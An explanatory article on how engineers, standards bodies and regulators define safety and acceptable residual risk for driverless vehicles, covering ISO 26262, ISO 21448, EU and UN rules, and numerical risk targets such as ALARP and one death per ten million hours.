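# What "Safe" Means for Self-Driving Systems and Where Engineering Standards Stop

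## Self-driving systems and the vocabulary of risk

A self-driving car is one that hardware and software can drive with nobody at the controls. Engineers began testing such cars in the 1950s. Companies began selling driverless taxi rides to the public around 2020, and by late 2026 these taxis provide hundreds of thousands of rides a week. Their makers and some regulators call them safe, but they do not always mean the same thing by the word. Arguments over its meaning borrow terms from robotics and risk engineering, most of which come up in a single ordinary manoeuvre.

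### One decision, from kerb to brakes

A car is travelling at 30 miles per hour along a city street when a pedestrian steps off the kerb between two parked vans, 25 metres ahead. The car covers 13.4 metres every second, so it will reach the pedestrian's path in about 1.9 seconds if it doesn't brake. Stopping on a dry road takes roughly 13 metres of hard braking. That leaves 12 metres, or 0.9 seconds, for everything that has to happen before the brakes start to slow the car.

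The first stage is sensing. Cameras record colour and texture but do not measure distance directly, and low sun can dazzle them. Lidar, which times the return of laser pulses, measures distance precisely but works less well in fog and heavy rain. Radar still works in fog and measures speed well, but its resolution is low. Many systems combine all three, while some use only cameras. No sensor on the car can detect a pedestrian hidden behind a van, and dirt on a lens can block a camera's view of pedestrians.

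Perception turns the raw signals into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a velocity. Machine learning matters most at this stage. Developers train a neural network on a very large number of labelled examples instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. The network gives each candidate object a score, and developers choose the minimum score at which the car treats a detection as real. If that threshold is high, the car will miss some people, but if it is low, the car will brake for shadows and plastic bags, and the driver behind may run into it. Unusual cases, such as someone crouching, using a wheelchair or carrying a mattress, are the hard ones. Perception also takes time. If the software needs three frames to estimate a walking speed and receives ten frames a second, the estimate uses up a third of the 0.9 seconds.

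Once the system has correctly identified the objects around it, it still has to predict whether the pedestrian will stop at the edge of the van, continue across or step back. Prediction software, now largely trained on recordings of real traffic, gives several possible paths and a probability for each. It can fail even when perception has worked perfectly, for instance by giving a low probability to the path the pedestrian takes. Road habits also differ between cities, so a model trained in one may do worse in another.

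The planner compares possible manoeuvres (brake hard, brake gently, move left within the lane) and scores each for collision risk, legality, comfort and progress. Some planners are mostly hand-written rules, some are mostly learned, and many mix the two. An engineer has to decide, directly or through the choice of training data, how hard the car should brake when the prediction gives a 10% chance that the pedestrian will keep walking. That decision is partly a judgement about how much to inconvenience passengers to reduce a given risk to a stranger. A planner can also create one hazard while avoiding another, as when it steers around the pedestrian and into the path of a cyclist.

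The last stage, control, converts the chosen path into steering angles and brake pressure many times a second. It usually uses conventional control engineering, but it depends on assumptions about the road. On a wet surface the same stop might take 22 metres, which would cut the time left for all the earlier stages from 0.9 seconds to about 0.2.

Each stage works only with what the one before it passes on, so a small early error can grow. Some developers now train a single network to handle most of the steps from sensor data to planned path. This avoids losing information between stages, but makes it harder to tell afterwards which part went wrong.

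Traditional vehicle safety engineering concentrated on broken parts, but much of the difficulty with self-driving lies in parts that work as designed and are still not good enough. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles for the EU market, defines a fault as an abnormal condition in hardware or software that can cause a failure. A camera that loses power has a fault. The regulation separately covers hazards that arise without a fault, and its examples include missed detections, fog, shadows, sunlight, and foreseeable mistakes by other road users. A perception network that misses a pedestrian against a low sun may be running exactly as its developers built it.

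### What the system does, and where

The same regulation also defines the other terms. The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does in real time to operate the vehicle: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights or horn. It does not include choosing the destination. The regulation divides the task into operational functions, which happen over milliseconds, such as braking for a sudden hazard, and tactical functions, which happen over seconds, such as picking a lane or judging a gap. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole task on a sustained basis within stated conditions.

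Those stated conditions are the operational design domain (ODD). They can include places, types of road, weather and hours of the day. Any claim about an ADS therefore applies only under particular conditions. A system with an excellent record on dry city streets in Phoenix may have no record on snow. Operators also change the conditions over time. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and began a gradual return at the end of July.

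When an ADS cannot continue driving because a sensor has failed or the weather has moved outside the ODD, it needs to reach what the European Commission calls the minimal risk condition, a "stable and stopped state" in which a crash is less likely. The word "minimal" suggests a lower risk than the definition requires. A car stopped in a live traffic lane is as "stable and stopped" as one in a parking bay, but it can block an ambulance or be hit from behind.

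SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance. Software may steer and brake at the same time, but a human driver must watch the road throughout, as with the Full Self-Driving (Supervised) feature in Tesla owners' cars. From Level 3 up, the system monitors the road. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request, while a Level 4 system can reach a safe stop unaided within its operational design domain (ODD). A Level 5 system, which nobody has achieved, would work everywhere. Today's driverless taxis are Level 4, and they are the main concern here.

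A "driverless" car can still get help from people. Remote staff can answer its requests, for example by confirming a way around a blocked lane. Under the EU rules, these remote operators may not drive the vehicle, and the ADS must keep performing the driving task. Such help is routine. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) used Waymo's filings with the state's utilities regulator to count 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California between July and September 2026, or about 4 for every 100 rides and 4.9 for every 1,000 miles.

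### Hazard, harm, risk and residual risk

Safety engineers distinguish between "hazard", "danger" and "risk", which mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech. Harm is injury or damage. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a car that detects pedestrians too late. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place.

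An invented example shows how the terms relate. A fleet drives 100 million miles a year, and a pedestrian steps out in front of one of its cars once every 10,000 miles, or 10,000 times a year. The car detects the pedestrian late in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, or 10 times a year. Half of these late detections end in a collision, and in the other half the pedestrian jumps back or the car brakes just in time. Each collision injures the pedestrian, so the risk from this hazard is 5 injuries per 100 million miles, 1 of them serious.

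The developer then adds a second type of sensor, which cuts late detections to one in 10,000, and makes the cars drive more slowly past parked vehicles, so that only one collision in ten causes a serious injury. Each year, the fleet will average one late detection, half a collision, and 0.05 serious injuries, or one serious injury every twenty years. This residual risk is small, but no further measure on the developer's list will bring it to zero.

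If the fleet grows fivefold and nothing else changes, the rate per mile stays the same, but the city should now expect a serious injury every four years. Whether the system is still as safe depends on whether safety is measured by the rate or by the number of people hurt. Safety measures can also create hazards. Slower cars may lead impatient drivers to overtake dangerously, and a full account of residual risk has to include the people injured as a result.

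Human driving has a residual risk too, the deaths that still occur despite seat belts, licences, speed limits and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, counts these deaths in the United States. It published its most recent figures on 10 November 2026 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. It estimated 16,750 deaths from January to June 2026, 2.5% fewer than in the same months of 2025, and a rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, down from 1.05.

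The half-year figure needs some care because rates tend to be lower early in the year. In 2014, the rate was 0.99 in the first quarter and 1.17 in the last, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate*. The full-year figure is the better one to remember. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives the latest as 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. That is one death every 91 million miles, a distance that would take someone driving 10,000 miles a year about nine thousand years to cover.

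Deaths are rare per mile even with ordinary drivers, so a new system has to drive a very long way before its death rate can be estimated reliably. The national figure is also a poor comparison for a robotaxi fleet, because it includes drunk drivers, rural highways at night, motorcycles and old cars with worn tyres. Robotaxis work mostly in cities, in vehicles that one company maintains.

### Driverless services in late 2026

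Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 cities open to riders at the start of September, and *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) counted 15 metropolitan areas in October. According to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026), the company had about 4,000 vehicles that month and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles up to June 2026, nearly nine-tenths of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. "Rider-only" means that no human driver is in the car, though there may be no rider either. In California, where Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in September, Hubbard found that 47.9% of the quarter's miles were driven with nobody in the car.

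Tesla's service is newer and much smaller. A crowd-sourced tracker put its fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles in early December, most of them in Texas and Florida. Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles at the same time, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not determine whether that total includes miles driven with a human supervisor on board. The two companies' mileages should not be compared until Tesla clarifies this.

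The Chinese search company Baidu runs a service called Apollo Go. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), an article on Baidu's third-quarter results, reports that by the end of October the service had reached 30 cities and driven more than 390 million autonomous kilometres (about 240 million miles). The article also lists driverless commercial service in Shenzhen and Dubai and road tests in London. Operations in the 30 cities range from first tests to fully driverless service (虎嗅网, *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？*, 2026). Wuhan, once Baidu's showcase, lost its commercial service after many cars stopped abnormally in late March, and in November Baidu was still testing there ahead of a phased return. Other companies also operate driverless vehicles.

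All of these fleets have some residual risk, and all of them are growing or trying to. The invented fleet above reduced its risk to one serious injury in twenty years, but whether that is low enough depends on what it is compared with. Engineering standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, so someone has to decide what is unreasonable. The numbers in the example were assumptions, but a real developer has to find them and persuade a regulator of them before the cars have driven far enough for crash records to show how often the rarest harms occur. The person most exposed to the remaining risk was the pedestrian, who had not ordered a taxi. The example therefore raises three separate questions: what level of risk is acceptable, how anyone can show that a system has reached it, and who bears the risk that remains.

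## Absence of unreasonable risk, the definition used in engineering standards

Automotive engineers usually take their definition of safety from ISO 26262, the industry's main standard for electronic systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2011 and revised it in 2018 to cover nearly all road vehicles. The standard deals with functional safety, meaning safety when electronics or software malfunction. Under its central method, engineers take one hazard at a time and decide how much care each one needs, rather than adding up a car's total risk and comparing the sum with a limit.

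### From a hazard to a requirement

Suppose the hazard is a sudden loss of braking on all four wheels. Engineers pair it with a situation in which it could hurt someone, such as approaching a queue of traffic at speed, and rate the pair on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often cars are in that situation. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and reflects how likely a typical driver is to prevent the injury. Total brake failure rates S3 because the crash can kill, E4 because cars need their brakes on almost every trip, and C3 because most drivers could not avoid the crash.

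The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. The standard uses a table, but adding the three digits gives the same result if none is zero. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality control is enough. The ratings for total brake failure add up to 10, so it is ASIL D. Losing only the rear brakes is less dangerous, and engineers typically rate it ASIL C.

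The engineers then write a safety goal, for example that the car must not lose braking on all wheels while moving. The goal is rated ASIL D, and so are the requirements they derive from it for the braking system, its hardware and its software. They may lower the level of individual parts by using two sufficiently independent ones, so that either can fail without the car losing its brakes. ISO writes in the standard's introduction that the levels specify which requirements apply "to avoid unreasonable residual risk". A higher level requires stricter methods of design, review and testing. For software, an ASIL specifies how carefully people must work, because nobody can calculate a failure rate for new code as they can for a resistor.

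The ratings involve judgement, so one company may rate a hazard C2 and another C3, and that difference changes the level. SAE International has published separate guidance to make such ratings more consistent.

### Controllability when nobody is driving

If a fault makes the car drift slowly towards the edge of its lane, an attentive driver can correct it with a small movement of the wheel. Engineers might therefore rate the fault S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B. Without a driver, nobody makes the correction, so the controllability rating rises to C3 and the same fault becomes ASIL D.

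Total brake failure is rated ASIL D with or without a human driver, but removing the driver still matters because a person whose brakes have failed can pull the parking brake, sound the horn and steer into a hedge. The C3 rating doesn't account for these actions, though they sometimes save people. In a driverless car, engineers have to build a substitute. The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires a car with damaged brakes or steering to bring itself to a stop "with consideration for the remaining performance". Some braking must therefore remain, which in practice means the car needs a second way to brake.

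An engineer who rates the drifting fault C1 because a backup computer will correct it is assuming that the backup is reliable, which is one of the things the analysis is meant to establish. It is better to treat the backup as part of the design and give it its own requirements. Similarly, a rating that relies on pedestrians or other drivers getting out of the way makes strangers part of the safety system. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), by Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman and University of Miami law professor William Widen, calls the use of controllability for uncrewed vehicles "potentially problematic".

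They also point out that ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require companies to consider the combined risk of separate hazards. Suppose a company lists 300 hazards and reduces each to one serious injury per billion miles. Each looks negligible, but together they cause a serious injury about every 3.3 million miles. UL 4600, a newer American standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding up the risks from separate hazards.

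### Systems that work as designed

A perception network may miss a pedestrian against a low sun without having any fault, and ISO 26262 offers little help with such cases. In its guide to the series, ISO (2018) excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is broken. This exclusion leaves out much of the danger in driver assistance, and even more of it in self-driving.

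ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the missing part, the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which it defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". These arise when the developers' specification is incomplete or the technology is not capable enough to meet it. Such a weakness can cause a crash without anything breaking, but it may do no harm for years until a triggering condition, such as low sun, exposes it. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that drove into the rear of an articulated bus it was following. Its software had detected both halves of the bus but tracked the front half and disregarded the rear.

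ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about a scenario and whether the system behaves hazardously in it.

- **Known and not hazardous.** A pedestrian uses a marked crossing in daylight and the car stops. The developers' job is to check that this is still true after each software update.
- **Known and hazardous.** A pedestrian crosses with the low sun behind them. The developers estimate how often this happens and how badly it could end, and then change something. They might add radar, slow the car down, or exclude that street at sunset from the operational design domain (ODD).
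- **Unknown and hazardous.** The bus belonged here if nobody had foreseen the problem before the crash. Developers cannot list these scenarios, so they search for them with long test drives, randomised simulations and crash reports. Once they find one, it becomes known and they can work on it.
- **Unknown and not hazardous.** Someone crosses the road in a dinosaur costume, which no developer has thought of, and the car stops anyway. This needs no repair. Until it happens, though, nobody can tell whether it belongs here or among the dangerous unknowns.

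The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable. How well this works depends on how the unknown hazards are distributed. In an invented example, cars in two cities each meet a hazardous scene once every 10,000 miles. The first city has only 10 kinds of hazardous scene, each occurring once every 100,000 miles. A test fleet that drives 10 million miles there will meet each kind about 100 times, and its developers can fix them all. The second city has 10,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 million miles, so the same amount of driving will reveal only about 950 of them. Fixing all of those reduces the rate from one hazardous scene every 10,000 miles to one every 11,000.

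Statisticians would call the second city's hazards heavy-tailed. Koopman and Widen argue that if real roads are like this, developers might be unable to find enough of the hazards before launch. ISO 21448 allows for repairs after release but presumes the risk is already reasonable on the first day. The example is a little too pessimistic, because it treats every kind of scene as a separate problem. A perception network that learns to handle one oddly shaped vehicle may also get better at handling others. Developers have to test how far that improvement extends.

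### Learned components

ISO 26262's software methods are suited to code that people write. Someone states a requirement, a programmer implements it, and a reviewer compares the two. A neural network learns its behaviour from training examples, so it has no line of code that a reviewer could compare with a requirement such as "detect people in wheelchairs".

In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a provisional specification that extends the two older standards to components that use artificial intelligence. Developers following it turn a safety requirement for the vehicle into requirements for the neural network, such as a maximum rate of missed pedestrians within 40 metres at dusk. They also treat the training and test data as an engineered product, with its own requirements, checks and maintenance. Koopman and Widen give the example of a training set with too few people in yellow clothing.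 A network trained on it may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. The developer should look for such gaps before training and test for them afterwards. The developer also has to monitor the component in use and argue, with evidence, that it is good enough for its role in the car.

ISO/PAS 8800 has no general pass mark. The number needed for the 40-metre requirement depends on how much risk from the whole vehicle counts as reasonable.

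### Who decides what is unreasonable

ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk judged "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts", and ISO 21448 adopts the same definition. Both standards therefore depend on a threshold that comes from outside engineering. Neither provides a survey, vote or court ruling that would establish this threshold, or a rule for cases where valid moral concepts conflict.

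In practice, the ASIL table stands in for society's judgement. A committee of engineers decided that S3, E4 and C3 together require the strictest methods, and a manufacturer that applies those methods treats the remaining risk as reasonable. This is easier to defend for brakes and airbags, where decades of recalls and lawsuits have shown roughly what the public will tolerate, than for driverless cars, which have a much shorter history.

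Some other definitions specify more clearly who judges the risk. The US military's system safety standard, which Koopman and Widen quote, defines acceptable risk as whatever "the appropriate acceptance authority is willing to accept". *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a white paper by a group of companies, requires the risk to be acceptable to the company developing the system and also under legal and social criteria. Koopman and Widen think this wording gives developers "an outsized vote".

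The European Commission replaced the moral test with a comparison. Under Article 2(28) of its 2022 regulation, a risk is unreasonable if people inside and outside the vehicle face more risk overall than they would if a person were driving, in similar transport services and situations within the ODD. People can in principle measure such an increase, unlike society's moral concepts.

The ISO and EU definitions can give different answers. A driverless minibus might give elderly people in a remote valley their first independent transport, at a crash risk 2% higher than that of a minibus with a driver. Many people would call that risk reasonable, but it is unreasonable under Article 2(28). Conversely, a fleet might injure 10% fewer people than human drivers do, while some of its crashes come from a defect that the company knew about and could have fixed cheaply. That fleet passes the comparison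 with human drivers, though a jury might well find the risk unreasonable.

The European threshold also changes with the road death rate. If the United States used the European definition, a system that exactly matched the death rate of human drivers in 2024 would have been about 8% over the threshold in 2025, because the national rate fell.

Article 2(28) does not specify how well the manual vehicle is driven, and an average driver and a careful one could produce quite different limits. An annex to the regulation makes the manufacturer responsible for defining the acceptance criteria, taking into account available accident data, the state of the technology, and data from "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, which amended the rules in March 2026, did not change this definition. It replaced three others,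 including those of operational and tactical functions, which no longer refer to milliseconds and seconds. It also added a much stricter rule that cars parking themselves at up to 30 km/h must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in their path. This is more realistic in a car park than on a city street, because a slow car can stop almost at once.

The United Nations now uses the same vocabulary. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation on 24 June 2026 requiring manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable safety risk. The systems must also perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July,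 and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth object within six months. A companion text covers countries such as the United States that belong to a different agreement. The law firm Sidley Austin found no quantitative performance requirements in the January draft of that text. Its *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each manufacturer would argue in a safety case that its residual risk is below the "unreasonable risk" threshold.

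In the spring of 2026, delegates were still negotiating what "unreasonable risk" covers. The answer matters commercially because manufacturers will have to report problems that appear in service. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it presents one within the ODD. This definition is circular, although it would prevent lapses from counting automatically. Another proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, refers to problems beyond "expected variability or acceptable degradation", so someone would still have to decide what is acceptable.

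### Different notions of safety in law

National laws are even less consistent. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) compared UN, EU, German and British rules. They distinguish an absolute notion of safety, which tolerates no risk, from a relative one, which tolerates a sufficiently low risk. None of the texts they examined explicitly defines "safety" or "risk", so they had to infer the meaning from the wording. The table shows some of their examples alongside the EU definition.

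| Rule | What it requires | Notion of safety |
|---|---|---|
| German ordinance on autonomous vehicles, sections 4 and 6 | Operation must not endanger life and limb, and authorities must revoke a permit if they cannot rule out such hazards | Absolute |
| Same ordinance, section 9 | No significant danger beyond the general risk typical of local traffic | Relative: about as safe as human driving |
| Same ordinance, annex 1 | Tests must be suitable for showing more safety than human-driven vehicles provide | Relative: safer than human driving |
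| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers | Relative: at least as safe as a good driver |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No increase in overall risk over comparable manual driving | Relative: no worse than human driving |

The German ordinance contains three different thresholds. Read literally, the strictest would ban every vehicle, since nobody can rule out all hazards to life. Another section requires a car to be removed from the road immediately if its minimal risk state endangers traffic, but any car stopped on a road poses some danger.

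The ordinance also cites the wrong technical standard. It requires at least three seconds to a possible collision at intersections, but lets manufacturers deviate from this after a systematic safety evaluation, for which it refers them to ISO 26262. That standard covers hazards caused by malfunctions. A car can pull out too close to another without any malfunction, and ISO 21448 is the standard that covers such hazards.

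Nolte and colleagues expect such wording to cause legal uncertainty, delay and perhaps court cases. They base this on the text of the laws and report no case of an authority refusing or revoking a permit on the literal reading. Officials may well apply the ordinance sensibly. They found the British act the most consistent of the four, though the detailed rules for implementing it did not yet exist when they wrote.

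### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen want to change the definition. Much of their argument rests on incidents in which nobody crashed. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later put the number at 74. In many such cases, the car had stopped, as designed, because it could not tell how to continue safely. ISO 26262 counts only injury to people as harm and considers only harm caused by malfunctions, so an analysis under it can miss a stopped car that is blocking a fire engine. No one proved that any of the incidents had injured a person, but the delays put people at risk.

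In Koopman and Widen's proposal, a system is acceptable if it "meets all safety constraints as shown by a safety case". A constraint is a limit that stakeholders place on risk or on some other aspect of the system. The absence of unreasonable risk can be one constraint, and a positive risk balance, meaning less total harm than human driving causes, can be another. Others could be rules of behaviour, such as leaving the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, regardless of the collision risk the car's software estimates, or avoiding a street where another robotaxi is already stuck. Koopman and Widen also drop the phrase "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case, because a sudden cloudburst can put a car outside its ODD and it still needs to respond safely.

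The change matters most when two aims conflict. If safety means low total risk, anything that lowers the total is an improvement. If it means meeting constraints, the total must stay below its limit and every other condition must also hold, so a good result on one cannot make up for a failure on another. Koopman and Widen give the example of a driving system recalled because its manufacturer had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. They imagine a study showing that rolling stops prevent enough rear-end collisions to reduce harm overall. The feature would then lower total risk but still violate a constraint to obey traffic law. A constraint could also rule out a design that reduces deaths overall but increases them among pedestrians.

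Nolte and colleagues agree that purely technical definitions can be too narrow, but they doubt that the field needs new ones. ISO's general standard on risk management already defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives can include mobility or obeying the law. Engineers could widen what they count as harm and keep the rest of the definition. Koopman and Widen had anticipated this position, arguing that a company that uses a standard mainly to demonstrate compliance has a strong incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation, so the standard's meaning should be explicit.

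That reply is convincing about companies, but legislators can keep the narrow definition and add duties alongside it. The European Commission did this in a 2022 regulation that requires cars to obey traffic rules and respond appropriately to emergency vehicles. The regulation also forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable, and it forbids designs that prioritize protecting occupants over people outside the car. These duties work much like Koopman and Widen's constraints, without changing what "unreasonable risk" means.

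There are other reasons to keep the present definition. Engineers have data on the probability and severity of injuries, whereas "importance to stakeholders", which Koopman and Widen include in their definition of risk, has no unit. A relative definition also lets engineers weigh risk against the benefits of transport. Nolte and colleagues note that an overly cautious car sacrifices mobility. If every stakeholder could add a constraint, perhaps no design would meet them all.

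Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026) object in *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* that ISO 21448 and UL 4600 cover only physical harm. They propose also assessing psychological risk by measuring people's trust, their sense of control and support, and how predictable they find the car. Their framework includes an integrity level modelled on the ASIL. Developers should care whether passengers are frightened, but if "safe" has to cover fear, traffic law and physical injury together, the public will learn less about any of them from a claim that a car is safe.

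Someone also has to set the constraints, just as someone has to decide which risks are unreasonable. Koopman and Widen's definitions imply that a developer must identify everyone a loss might affect, but a company that makes this list itself could leave out the fire department, for example. The definitions also include no procedure for settling disputes among the people affected.

The two sides are closer than their definitions suggest, since both would keep a limit on unreasonable risk and both accept that cars have other obligations. They disagree about whether the definition of "safety" should include those obligations, so that a company could not claim to meet the standard while ignoring them. ISO could settle this in its current revision of ISO 26262. Comments on a working draft of the new vocabulary closed on 3 March 2026, and the draft's scope is still hazards caused by malfunctioning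 electronics.

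## Numerical targets for acceptable risk

A developer who claims that a system's residual risk is reasonable needs a number to compare it with. ISO 21448 doesn't supply one, but it lists principles that developers may use to derive one, chiefly ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), GAMAB (globally at least as good), MEM (minimum endogenous mortality) and positive risk balance. The first three come from older industries, whose engineers and courts had to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) describes the data that each principle needs.

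### Four ways to choose a number

ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable" and comes from British workplace law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner's death in a rock fall, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. British regulators later added an upper and a lower limit. For a member of the public, they treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The court's cost test applies between these limits.

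Suppose a second radar would cost $400 a car, or $8 million for a fleet of 20,000, and would prevent one death over the fleet's life. If the regulator values preventing a death at $10 million, ALARP requires the company to fit the radar. If the radar costs $1,500 a car, the cost is three times the benefit, and the company and the regulator can argue over whether that is grossly disproportionate. The test doesn't compare the fleet with human drivers, so a fleet ten times safer than they are still fails if the company left out the $400 radar. ALARP therefore catches cheap, known defects that a comparison with human driving can miss. Its weakness is that it relies on a study of which further measures are feasible, a subject the company knows far more about than the regulator does.

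GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good") comes from French railways. It requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the comparable system already in use. "Overall" allows a new metro line to be worse in one respect if it makes up for it in others. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes the principle more strictly, as requiring the new system to be safer than the old one. Under either version, the required level of safety depends on which existing system the developer picks for comparison. It could be taxis with drivers, all cars in the city, or last year's robotaxis. If it is last year's robotaxis, the requirement gets stricter every time the technology improves.

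MEM (minimum endogenous mortality) starts from the death rate of the people least likely to die of natural causes, who are children between about 5 and 15. Railway engineers put it at 2 in 10,000 a year. They assumed that a person is exposed to about 20 technical systems and allowed each system a twentieth of that rate, which gives 1 death per 100,000 people a year. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, in a population of some 340 million, or more than 11 per 100,000. A regulator who applied MEM to road traffic as a whole would therefore be asking for a more than tenfold improvement. Child mortality in rich countries has also fallen since engineers chose the figure, so an updated limit would be stricter.

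Positive risk balance is the only one of the four developed for automated driving. An ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules on the subject in June 2017. Under the second rule, authorities may approve automated systems only if the systems promise to reduce harm compared with human driving. The commission accepted that some residual risk is unavoidable and did not think it should block a system whose overall balance is positive. But reducing total harm is not the only condition for approval. The same rule puts the protection of individuals above utilitarian calculation, and another forbids setting one victim off against another in an unavoidable crash.

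Op den Camp and de Gelder define the balance by comparison with a "state of the art" human-driven vehicle. This is a stricter benchmark than the average car on the road, which may be a decade old and have no automatic emergency braking.

ISO 21448 includes an example of deriving a numerical target from a principle. An automatic emergency braking system sometimes brakes when there is no hazard, and the car behind may hit the braking car. The developer divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. With invented figures of 3 trillion miles and 2 million collisions, human drivers have one every 1.5 million miles, so the system may brake falsely no more than once in that distance. A safety factor of two would make the limit once every 3 million miles. Betschinske and colleagues interpret this as a positive risk balance and find two errors in it. The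 limit is too strict because most false braking does not end in a collision, but too lenient because the system will not prevent every rear-end collision that human drivers cause.

### One death in ten million hours

In a footnote to its 2022 regulation on automated driving, the European Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death every ten million hours, as an indicative criterion for bringing a system to market. The Commission based this figure on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars.

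At an average of 30 miles per hour, a target of one death per ten million hours equals one death per 300 million miles, or 0.33 per 100 million miles. The American rate in 2025 was 1.10, so the system would have to be 3.3 times safer than American drivers. That multiple changes with the average speed, because the target is per hour and most road statistics are per mile.

| Average speed | Deaths per 100 million miles at the EU figure | Times safer than the US average of 1.10 |
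|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1.00 | 1.1 |
| 15 mph | 0.67 | 1.7 |
| 30 mph | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| 45 mph | 0.22 | 5.0 |
| 65 mph | 0.15 | 7.2 |

A shuttle that averages 9 miles per hour could meet the EU figure with the same death rate per mile as the average American driver. A car driven only on motorways would need a much lower death rate per mile to meet it.

The national average is the wrong comparison for either of them, though, because human death rates also depend on the road. As an invented example, suppose human drivers have 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles on a motorway at 65 miles per hour, and 1.0 on city streets at 15. The motorway is then twice as safe per mile but more than twice as dangerous per hour, with 3.3 deaths every ten million hours against 1.5 in the city. To reach the EU figure, an automated driving system (ADS) would have to be 3.3 times safer than human drivers on the motorway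 but only 1.5 times safer in the city. The same reversal could occur on real roads wherever the faster ones are also safer per mile.

The footnote's wording is also ambiguous. It does not specify whether to count the hours a robotaxi spends waiting at the kerb with its system switched on, when there is hardly any risk, or whether to include deaths in crashes that another driver caused. If 20,000 robotaxis each ran for 12 hours a day, the figure would allow almost nine deaths a year. Human drivers covering the same distance at 30 miles per hour would have about 29, at the American rate of deaths per mile.

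The JRC, the Commission's research centre, treats the figure as an example in its guidance on the regulation. It notes that the underlying accident data do not account for careful drivers or the latest technology, both of which manufacturers must consider where data exist. Manufacturers may also choose another measure, such as injuries, collisions or impact energy, if they can show that safety is no lower than that of similar services. The JRC suggests that they allow for the public's low tolerance of crashes involving automated vehicles and tighten their criteria over time.

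The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 but did not change Annex II, which contains the footnote, so the figure is still only indicative.

### The cost of waiting

A strict target can lead to more deaths if it keeps a useful technology off the road. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), from the American research institute RAND, raised the possibility of allowing cars that were not yet as safe as human drivers, because early use might improve them quickly enough to save more lives overall. Such a policy would initially fail both the German and the EU tests.

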